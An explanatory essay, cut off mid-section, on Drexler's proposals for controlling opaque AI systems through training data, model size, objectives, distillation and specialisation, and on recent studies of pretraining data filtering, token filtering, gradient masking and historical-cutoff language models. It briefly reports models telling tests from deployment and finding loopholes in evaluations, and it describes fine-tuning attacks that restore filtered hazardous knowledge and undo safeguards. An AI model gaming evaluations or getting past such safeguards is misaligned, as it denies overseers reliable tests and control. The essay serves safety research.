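# Constraining AI systems through controls on how they are developed

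## What can be controlled without seeing inside the system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of numbers that a computer adjusts until the network does well on a set of examples. The engineers who build a network usually cannot say how it represents a given fact or skill. But they choose which examples it receives, how many adjustable numbers it has, what score the adjustment should improve, whether the numbers can still change after release, and which other software the network can reach. Each of these choices is an external control point, meaning a feature of development or use that people can set without knowing how the system represents anything inside. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, assembled these control points into an approach to AI safety in two reports (2015 and 2019) for the Future of Humanity Institute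 (FHI), then a research institute at the University of Oxford.

### Parameters, data and objectives

A neural network passes its input through layers of small processing units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and the weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the values that training sets. During training, the network produces an output for an example from the training data, the objective turns that output into a score, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The objective is also called the loss function or, in some kinds of training, the reward. For a language model, it might measure how well the network predicts the next word of a text. After enough repetitions, the network also does well on examples that were not in its training data.

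The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into stages, each of which gives developers something different to control. Developers first collect and filter data, and can remove material on dangerous subjects. They then pre-train a base model with broad general knowledge, which takes weeks or months of computation on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Next, they fine-tune the base model on narrower material, such as radiological images. Some of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. They then build a system by joining the model to other components. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface and web access. After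 release, developers keep updating the system, often by more fine-tuning or by connecting it to databases of recent facts.

None of this shows what the network has learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Watching one neuron at a time to see what activates it often fails to show what a network has learned, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

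One explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one feature is active, measuring along its own direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can discard as noise. If two are active at once, they interfere with each other and each measures only 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as few features are active together, but neither neuron represents a single feature. A layer with thousands of neurons can represent far more features this way, and researchers start without a list of the directions.

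In their survey, Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. But they also describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how the models do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

### The situation Drexler planned for

Drexler took opacity as a starting assumption. He had outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems to Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, around 1990. Minsky suggested that he write them up, and by his own account he procrastinated. A talk at FHI in December 2014 finally led to a short report, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, where he addressed readers who already knew Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom had argued that a superintelligent agent, a system far more capable than people and acting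 on goals of its own, would be very hard to control, and that an adequate solution might be a long time coming. Drexler asked what developers could do in the meantime. His reference problem combines four conditions:

1. AI technology has reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended recursive improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
2. The content and mechanisms of these systems are effectively opaque.
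3. Pressure to apply AI ensures that people will use superintelligence widely.
4. Nobody has a fully adequate solution to the problems of superintelligent agents ready to implement.

He deliberately chose a hard case, reasoning that measures that help there could also help in easier ones. Interim measures would allow more time for research and let people experiment with the new technology. They might also let people apply superintelligent problem-solving to the control problem.

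Several of the conditions resemble those of today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the inner workings of models "poorly understood", puts the number of people who use general-purpose AI in daily life at almost a billion, and finds significant limitations in existing safeguards. On recursive improvement, it lists AI systems speeding up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030.

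Drexler then compared two routes out of this situation. On the high-risk route, developers let recursive improvement run unguided until a superintelligent system emerges. The system acquires broad knowledge of the world, forms explicit long-range goals, makes plans of global scope and finds effective ways to carry them out. On the low-risk route, developers measure each round of improvement and can repeat it. They use this process to produce superintelligent learners that contain as little information as possible, then teach copies of them specialised subjects. The resulting systems explore solutions to problems people set, use the computing resources people assign, and finish by delivering an answer. Drexler pointed out that part of this was already ordinary research practice, because developers saved checkpoints (copies of a system's state from which work can restart) and recorded the steps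 that led to an interesting result.

These controls depend heavily on an assumption about timing. Drexler supposed that the ability to improve AI systems arrives before any system becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can arrange this order by returning to an early, harmless checkpoint and redeveloping along another path. Either way, they would be applying the controls to a system that is not working against them. An objector might not take that for granted today, and there is some evidence to support the objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to find loopholes in evaluations. This is well short of resisting their developers, but it means that a developer who wants to restart from an earlier checkpoint has to establish that it is harmless, and behavioural tests alone may not be enough.

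### Learning ability and competence

The low-risk route calls for a superintelligent system that knows almost nothing. Drexler argues that this is coherent because people use the word "intelligence" for both competence, meaning what a system can already do, and the ability to learn. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its competence, as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. An infant has hardly any adult competence, but people call it intelligent because of its ability to learn.

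Infants also show how little specific content a learner needs at the start. A newborn knows no vocabulary and no grammar of any particular language, yet can learn whichever language it hears. Drexler described this as combining strong prior assumptions about the abstract structure of language with very weak ones about its concrete content. A learner cannot guess that content, because without specific information it cannot know whether to produce a dictionary of Chinese, English or Klingon.

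*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes learning from competence. An expert counts as intelligent because of competence, and would still solve problems brilliantly if a drug blocked the formation of new long-term memories. Separating the two in people takes an injury or a drug, but it is routine in software, because each released version of an AI system can perform tasks without changing. In reinforcement learning, for example, rewards shape the system during training, and the trained system then works without receiving any.

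If a system's ability to learn is distinct from its competence, developers can control the two separately. They can keep a strong learner that has not yet learned anything dangerous, and they can deploy a competent system that has stopped learning. Drexler thought that people who conflate learning and competence overlook both options, because they assume that an intelligent system must keep changing and must already know a great deal.

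Developers already release fixed versions of their systems, but they do not currently have the strong, empty learner that the low-risk route calls for, because pre-training gives a language model its general abilities and an enormous stock of facts in the same run and in the same weights. In 2015 Drexler wrote that machine learning already kept learning ability and knowledge separate, because developers started with a compact learning program and added the data afterwards. That is still true of the program, but much less true of the base models from which most development now starts.

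### Opaque parts with known limits

The 2019 report grew out of documents that Drexler circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He wanted to counter the habit of equating advanced AI with a powerful agent. He proposed treating AI instead as an expanding set of services, such as translation or engineering design, provided by many separate systems. He was less alarmed by the opacity of each component in this view, because people can set and monitor what passes between components.

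In his ninth section, Drexler argued that a network's knowledge has bounds, even though its scope may be fuzzy. Information that is missing from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will be missing from its internal state and its outputs. Reasoning can go beyond what the inputs state, but only within limits. He gave the example that no one could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Similarly, if one component has never received a piece of information, a second component that gets all its inputs from the first will lack it too, however the two encode their messages. Drexler considered such points fundamental, and held that they apply to digital, analogue or quantum hardware and at any level of intelligence.

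He also claimed that skills far from a system's task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent". This claim is weaker than the one about information. A system can get information only from its inputs or by working it out from them, so the claim about information goes wrong only if developers misjudge what the inputs contain or what the system could infer. That is easy to misjudge with trillions of examples from across the internet. The claim about skills is a prediction about what training produces, and it depends on a task narrow enough to make unrelated abilities useless and an objective that penalizes keeping them. Predicting the next word of any text is a broad task, and models that begin with that objective go on to write software and solve mathematics problems.

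### The catalogue of control points

Drexler listed the controls in 2015 and again in 2019, when he called them "affordances". The first list has five techniques. The second adds optimisation, which Drexler reasoned would remove whatever a bounded task does not need if applied strongly enough. The table groups the controls roughly in the order a developer would meet them.

| Control point | What developers set | Stage | What the setting should limit |
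|---|---|---|---|
| Information inputs | Which information the system receives, with a record of it (knowledge metering) | Data collection, every round of training, and use | The scope of the system's knowledge |
| Model size and computation | The number of parameters, and the time and memory available for a task | Before training, and again in use | How much information the parameters can store (capacity), and how much inference and planning the system can carry out beyond its task |
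| Objective | The score that training improves, including any charge for resources or side effects | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Off-task capabilities, meaning abilities the system has but does not need |
| Distillation | A demand for the smallest system that can still learn, or still perform, the chosen tasks | Once a capable system exists, and optionally again after specialist training | Knowledge left over from earlier development |
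| Immutability and checkpoints | Whether parameters and internal state may change between tasks, and which saved copy begins each task | Development and deployment | The build-up of information from one task to the next |
| Specialist composition | The domain of each component, and the channels that link components to one another and to users | Specialist training and system integration | The breadth of any single component, and the information that reaches it |

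Drexler used "distillation" to mean a search for the learning system with the shortest complete description, and the "MDL" in his title stands for minimum description length. The word now nearly always means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is a different procedure with a different purpose.

Developers could combine the settings to build a theorem prover, one of Drexler's own examples of a narrow but powerful specialist, without knowing what any particular neuron does. They would train it on formal mathematics and leave out natural language, history and politics. They would give it no more parameters than proving theorems requires, and score it on correct proofs with a penalty for computation. A second round of distillation could remove what it did not need for proofs, including the ability to go on learning. The prover would start each problem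 from the same saved copy, so nothing could carry over from one problem to the next. It would accept and return only mathematical expressions, and a separate component would deal with the human user.

### What Drexler did not claim

A theorem prover is a favourable case, and Drexler did not suggest that every useful system would be as easy to confine. He wrote in 2015 that the techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because someone could combine specialists into a larger system with unconstrained superintelligent abilities. He gave a set of specialists for engineering design as an example of a safer architecture, but acknowledged that a system could follow this template and still pose unacceptable risks, because circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum of reasoning from ends to means. He also left open which controls work independently and which would fail together.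 When FHI announced the report, it called the potential range of safe applications an open question.

Drexler was equally careful in 2019. He wrote that listing possible control measures does not mean asserting that any of them will be "necessary or sufficient", and that developers should decide which to apply, and how strictly, as they gain experience. He expected the controls to reduce but not solve the problem of powerful autonomous agents. The same services that help developers build safe tools would help other people build dangerous agents, and he thought someone would probably build one unless others actively prevented it. Even so, the *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, based on a 2017 version of the text, finds merit in his ideas but recommends much more uncertainty about AI than his writing often implies.

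OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a large language model, a month after Drexler's 2019 report came out. When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he judged that its general picture of AI development had held up well, including the argument about bounding opaque components, although the technology had developed very differently from what he expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. Instead, one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers fitted it to a role afterwards through fine-tuning and prompts. He regarded this as another way to specialise, flawed but still bounded. He also conceded that general agents now looked more directly achievable than he had thought, and that a model trained on human writing could readily play the part of an agent with dangerous plans if someone prompted it to. This change substantially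 affects the control points, because prompting a model to act as a translator removes nothing from its weights.

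## Choosing what the system is taught

Drexler intended knowledge metering, which is controlling and recording what a system receives, for a learner that starts with almost no knowledge. People would tutor it from a chosen curriculum and could then audit what they had taught it. Developers of language models instead start with a copy of a large part of the web and try to remove the unwanted parts.

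An oversight costs something different in each case. If nobody thinks of a topic when writing a curriculum, the system stays ignorant of it. If nobody thinks of it when designing a filter, the system learns it. Even so, filtering suits the way developers already build language models, and researchers have now tested it in some detail. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Name the knowledge to exclude, and find or write a test for it.
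2. Divide that subject from its neighbours, which the system should still learn.
3. Classify the documents in the training data, or the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) within them.
4. Remove the matches, or isolate what the model learns from them in parameters that developers can delete later.
5. Train the model.
6. Test it for the excluded abilities and for the wanted ones, and see how easily someone could put the excluded ones back.

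### Drawing the boundary

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) followed these steps with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to build models with little knowledge of the biology someone might misuse. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless background. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the subjects to exclude and 66,360 on general biology to keep, and in practice these two sets defined the boundary. The team did not try to settle where acceptable biology ends, though they acknowledged that a real developer would have to.

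Drexler began by dividing knowledge according to a standard list of academic disciplines. He thought a minimal learner would need to retain only the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic. Most of biology is contingent knowledge (facts that reasoning alone cannot supply), and so is any chemistry that depends on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. Whole disciplines are much too coarse a division for a general assistant, because few developers would give up all of biology to exclude a small part of it.

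In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried a more precise filter, removing medicine while keeping biology. They chose medicine because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, with or without a filter. Even this distinction depends heavily on context, since the word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the surrounding text.

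Filtering training data by date gives a cleaner boundary than filtering it by subject. If a model trained only on text written before 1930 correctly answered a question about the 1940s, and could hardly have guessed the answer, this would show that later text had leaked into its training data, perhaps through a modern introduction scanned along with an old novel or a book catalogued under the wrong year. Filtering by subject rarely allows such a clear test. If a model without medical training answers a medical question, it may have read a document that the filter missed, learned the fact from a permitted biology text, or worked it out from other facts.

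Even a very small leak can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which Radford helped develop, learned from English web pages, a few of which contained short French quotations. This was enough for people to get some basic French out of it. A filter that sorted whole pages by language would have passed those pages as English.

### Sorting half a billion documents

The training data for *Deep Ignorance* contained about 500 million documents, too many for people to read, and processing them all with a large model would have taken too much compute. O'Brien and colleagues sorted them in two stages. For the first stage, they used a large language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers on excluded subjects. They discarded terms that were also common in general biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A simple text search then passed any document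 with fewer than two of these terms straight into the training data, including almost 92% of the web pages.

A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then estimate how likely each remaining document was to contain excluded material. Most of the labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts can appear in a lecture or an exam, so the team also had a model rewrite papers as lectures and exams and trained the classifier on the results.

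They compared two main settings. The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more blocked terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training run. The weak filter did the same in the main run, but used the classifier in a final phase of training that was rich in scientific text. In that phase, the weak filter removed 4.96% of documents and the strong filter removed 9.36%. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models repeated a small part of the remaining text to make up the difference.

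Preparing and applying the filter took at most 0.83% as much computation as training the model, in the version that ran both stages on all the text. The main drawback of filtering is that it also removes useful text.

### What a filter misses and what it wastes

Every classifier misses some hazardous text and wrongly flags some harmless text. Its recall is the share of hazardous text that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged text that is hazardous. A classifier can have very high recall and very low precision, especially when hazardous text is rare.

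Take a corpus of 10¹² tokens, of which 0.1% are hazardous. That makes 10⁹ hazardous tokens and 9.99 × 10¹¹ harmless ones. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the hazardous text and wrongly removes 1% of the rest:

- hazardous tokens removed: 0.95 × 10⁹ = 9.5 × 10⁸
- hazardous tokens left: 0.05 × 10⁹ = 5 × 10⁷
- harmless tokens removed: 0.01 × 9.99 × 10¹¹ ≈ 10¹⁰

The filter removes more than ten harmless tokens for every hazardous one, so its precision is only about 9%. It reduces the share of hazardous tokens from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000, but 50 million of them remain, enough to fill 500 books of 100,000 tokens each.

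The developer can trade one error for the other. The classifier gives each document a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which a document goes. Here is the same corpus with two invented alternatives on either side of the first filter:

| Threshold | Hazardous text caught | Harmless text wrongly removed | Hazardous tokens left | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 200 million | 1 billion |
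| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 million | 10 billion |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 10 million | 50 billion |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one removes about 60 harmless tokens for each extra hazardous token caught, and moving from the middle to the strict setting removes about 1,000. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much harm the last few million hazardous tokens could do and on which subjects the lost text comes from. A classifier's mistakes cluster in subjects close to the one it targets. If biology made up 2% of this corpus and all the mistakes fell there, the middle setting would delete half of the biology text and the strict setting would delete all of it.

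O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so a document was removed if the classifier gave it just over a 1% chance of containing excluded material. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed only about 2% of the documents in the final phase. Their blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a mixed set of test documents. The precision figure does not carry over to the real training data, because more than a third of the test documents were on the excluded subjects, a far higher share than anyone would expect on the open web. They did not measure precision on the training data because labelling enough documents would have been a large job.

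The researchers read a sample of what the weak filter had removed. Some of it was biomedical research, as intended. The rest included a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, a programmers' discussion about protecting software from reverse engineering, and some French translation exercises that mentioned drought. The researchers concluded that their filters probably had a high rate of false positives and that better engineering could reduce it.

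Rathi and Radford usually set their threshold by F1, which gives recall and precision equal weight, but they also tried much harsher thresholds on models of up to 521 million parameters. With enough scale, the harsher filters gave a better combination of medical ignorance and general knowledge, because a larger model can learn a wanted subject from less text. However, these filters also made every model somewhat worse at the wanted subjects. Over-removal therefore makes most sense for a developer with plenty of computation and spare text in the neighbouring fields. A developer who wants an expert biology model may have neither, since expert text is scarce and much of it lies close to the boundary.

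### Testing for ignorance

A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the material. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. Three other language models could answer 405 of the questions correctly from the wording of the options alone, without seeing the question. The team removed those questions and kept the remaining 868. They also ran a second version of the test, which never shows the model the options together and scores it on which answer it assigns the highest probability.

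On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, the model with the strong filter 35% and the one with the weak filter 34%. On the second version, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones 24% and 27%, about what guessing would give. Average scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense barely changed with the strong filter and rose slightly with the weak one. To test whether the filtered models did worse because they had seen fewer questions in this format, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

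This work was all done on a small scale. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full public test, so there was little knowledge to remove. Removing knowledge from a model that starts with a much higher score would be harder.

The more striking results came from trying to put the knowledge back. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can fine-tune it on any data. Most safeguards added after training fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, apparently because the knowledge is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models directly on the excluded papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, adjusts a trained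 network to scramble its processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, not specifically about biology, undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could run one for longer at little extra cost. The researchers think good data would be harder to get, since the WMDP tests and papers together cost over $200,000 to make. They have not measured how much data an attacker would need for truly dangerous material, and they point out that their own attacks show only the minimum an attacker could achieve.

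Filtering also doesn't control what information people give the model after training. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with a particular paper's abstract but could hardly answer without it. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well. Controls on information therefore have to cover use as well as training, and filtering is only a partial control on a model with open access to a search engine. Circuit breaking helped by making the models worse at using the supplied text, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. No combination of the two worked against an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

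Filtering training data doesn't seem to work for every kind of unwanted behaviour. Earlier attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text had mixed results, and left some models easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and much less well on general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits Drexler's argument, which was about missing information and hardly addressed general tendencies.

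### Filtering tokens

When a training document contains one unwanted paragraph, a developer who filters whole documents must either discard the useful text around it or keep the paragraph too. Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. In a news story about a war, for instance, their filter can hide a sentence about a disease outbreak and leave the rest.

First they needed labels for single tokens, which hardly anyone produces by hand. They analysed an existing language model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that researchers can describe in words. They found about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens to catch "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a small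 classifier on these labels and used it to sort the whole corpus.

This method is consistent with the principle that developers need not see inside the system they are training, because the features came from a separate, finished model. The features were also optional, since the filters were only slightly worse when Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document.

The experiments compared two ways of handling a medical token. Loss masking lets the model read the token but does not reward it for predicting the token correctly. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal had the stronger effect, but it left gaps in the surrounding text.

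To compare filtering tokens with filtering whole documents, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters on data with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. Among models that were equally poor at medicine, those trained with token filtering were better at biology. The researchers then tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest model trained with token filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

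The factor of 7,000 is based on how well the models predict medical text, which the filter directly interferes with, so tests of medical knowledge are a better guide. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Token filtering also made the largest models' answers to everyday health questions far less accurate. One answer, for example, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford give the drop in accuracy as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

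An answer like that is harmless in a laboratory but could be dangerous in a product, so a developer would want the model to decline. Rathi and Radford found that token removal made this easier to teach. After some training in refusing health questions, the model with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no marked rise in refusals elsewhere. Some earlier work had suggested instead that a model must know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the task is easy after token removal because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. For the same reason, the model has trouble telling one unfamiliar subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, which limits how precisely a developer can set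 rules within the excluded area.

Token filtering depends heavily on good labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the labels on 11% of tokens, and when they flipped more of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They also relied on labelling models far more capable than the ones they were training. A frontier developer lacks this advantage, because the model it is training is meant to be the most capable one available.

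It is unclear whether the tokens a filter misses matter more or less as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size. But experiments on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious text in the training data, suggest that changing a model's behaviour takes about the same number of planted documents whatever the model's size. If so, a larger model would need a more accurate filter for the same protection. Both findings can be true, because text designed to alter behaviour is different from stray facts. Larger models also learn more from each example, however, and Rathi and Radford, whose largest model is tiny by current standards, accept that their trend might reverse in a model able to pick up a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses.

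### Confining a topic to removable parameters

Because the filter will miss some material, another approach tries to control where in the network the knowledge ends up. For each example, training computes a gradient, which is a set of changes to the network's parameters. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer sets aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and directs the gradients from that subject into it. After training, the developer deletes that part.

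Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It treats the training data in three ways:

- If a label marks an example as unwanted, the whole network processes it, but only the reserved parameters change.
- If a label marks an example as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off while the network processes it, so the rest learns to manage without them.
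- If an example has no confident label, training goes on as normal and may change anything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The earlier version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the neurons' outputs, which disturbed the learning of other parameters and let some of the unwanted knowledge leak into them. Blocking gradients at the parameters themselves reduces both problems.

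Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in the hazardous subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those parameters too, although nothing forces it to. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts changed each part of the network. Deleting the reserved parameters therefore also removes much of what the model learned from hazardous text that the classifier missed.

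They measured the effect by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. When they deliberately left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved parts, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of less than 1%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and larger models leaked less than smaller ones. With ordinary filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

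At those rates, the 50 million hazardous tokens left over in the worked example would teach a model about as much as 250,000 to 1 million such tokens normally would. No one has shown that the rates hold for a large model or a real hazard, and Spanish is unusually easy to tell from English.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues used selective gradient masking to train a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's own topic labels to identify biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model trained with selective gradient masking was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, it did worse than the model filtered only for biology but better than the one filtered more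 broadly.

This precision takes extra computation. The model's general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% or 6% less computation (Shilov and colleagues give both figures). The gap was larger in the Spanish experiment, where the model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

Confinement and filtering were about equally resistant to later training. When the researchers fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on biology, the masked and broadly filtered models each took 350 steps to catch up with an unfiltered one, and the narrowly filtered model took 325. A model treated with RMU, a standard method for removing knowledge after training, took only 50. The resistance seems to come from keeping the knowledge out of the remaining weights, whether by masking or filtering.

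Document filtering is the best starting point for most developers because it takes few resources, requires no changes to the training program, and has worked in much larger models than the other methods have. Token filtering makes more sense when hazardous passages are scattered through useful text. Selective gradient masking is attractive when labels are unreliable, but it requires changing the training run itself, and the evidence for it comes from very small models.

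### Filtering in released models

Several large developers say that they filter their training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in 2025, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's Gemma team, and found that none precisely described what was removed, how much was removed, the method used, or how the result was judged. Anthropic did publish an experiment by Chen and colleagues that year, which Rathi and Radford cite as further evidence that filtering documents can suppress knowledge related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

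Nobody outside the developer can repeat even simple calculations about a filter's effects without knowing its recall and precision on the real training data, the share of text it removed from each subject, and the same model's test scores with and without it. Proving that the developer used the data it describes is a separate problem.

Developers have a good reason not to release the documents a filter removes, because together they form a collection of the most hazardous material in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed documents.

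Some people, such as medical researchers and people working on defences against biological attack, will also need the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the filtered model to the public and a full version to users it trusts. The company would not have to train the full version from scratch, because a developer can add the excluded material back fairly efficiently, though the same retraining would still be expensive for an attacker. Selective gradient masking gives both versions in one training run, because the developer can keep a copy of the complete model before deleting the reserved parameters.

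## What a system can infer beyond its training data

Even if a filter removed every document that states a fact, the model might still infer the fact from the remaining documents. Drexler's claim about missing information helps a developer only if the information really is missing, which can be hard to know.

Drexler's examples, the vocabulary of an unknown language and the encyclopaedia article, are clear cases of what a system cannot work out by reasoning. But he acknowledged in 2015 that when a system has informal knowledge of the world, the extent of inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". One of his open questions was when a body of knowledge might yield unexpected conclusions. Language models learn mostly from informal knowledge of the world, so these examples reveal little about what they can infer.

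### Models that have read only old books

Some recent language models were trained almost entirely on historical documents. Nobody could deduce the details of later decades from these documents, so the models are a good test of whether information left out of training stays unknown to a model. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They gave it and several similar models descriptions of 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, and asked them to explain each event and give its year. The strict standard for a correct answer required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the description, while a relaxed standard ignored the year.

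The largest of these models is Talkie. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff: strict / relaxed | Events after the cutoff: strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
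| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

These results fit Drexler's claim, though TypewriterLM is weak evidence. It gave strictly correct answers about only 6% of the events it could have read about, so the test might also have missed some knowledge of later events. Talkie showed far more knowledge of the years before its cutoff and still showed almost none of the years after. Some of the relaxed passes may also be sensible guesses, because the questions described the events.

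Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaked answers, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated sources. The library catalogue dated some journals by the year the series began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter. They also mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". They count Talkie's correct naming of the US president in 1936 as a leak too, but a good guess is harder to rule out in that case because Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930.

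Modern knowledge can also get in after pre-training, because developers usually teach a model to follow instructions with examples written by people today or by current models. Luo and colleagues instead built the answers in their examples from words in historical passages, plus a short list of function words such as "the". They also trained their own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that its vocabulary would contain no modern words. Asking a current model to pretend it is 1913 is much easier but, as *Time Machine Experiments* notes, does not reliably remove what the model knows about later events.

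A model that lacks information may still answer confidently. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, after deleting every English letter and Arabic numeral. They measured how well it predicted text using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Its average perplexity was 229 on ordinary Classical Chinese prompts and 28,129 on English, which is worse than guessing uniformly from its vocabulary of 16,000 tokens. When asked in Chinese about modern inventions, it still gave answers, describing the internet in the style of a Qing dynasty official writing about manufacturing and explaining Bitcoin in terms of ceremonial jade.

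The model used phrases such as "I do not know" in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, probably because courtiers in its training texts used them out of politeness. A developer therefore cannot determine what a model has learned from its answers alone, and the probabilities it assigns are more informative. Its average perplexity was 31 for 92 real historical events and 75 for 92 invented ones, although its writing sounded equally confident about both.

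### What information theory guarantees

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes Drexler's claim precise. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits. Let X be a fact that could have turned out in several ways, and D all the data that go into making a model. Then

I(X;D) = H(X) − H(X|D),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the fact beforehand and H(X|D) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the data. For example, suppose a village holds its market on one of seven equally likely days, so that H(X) = log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If the data always narrow this down to two equally likely days, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and I(X;D) is about 1.8 bits.

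Training computes the model's weights, W, from D, perhaps with the help of random numbers unrelated to X. The inequality states that

I(X;W) ≤ I(X;D).

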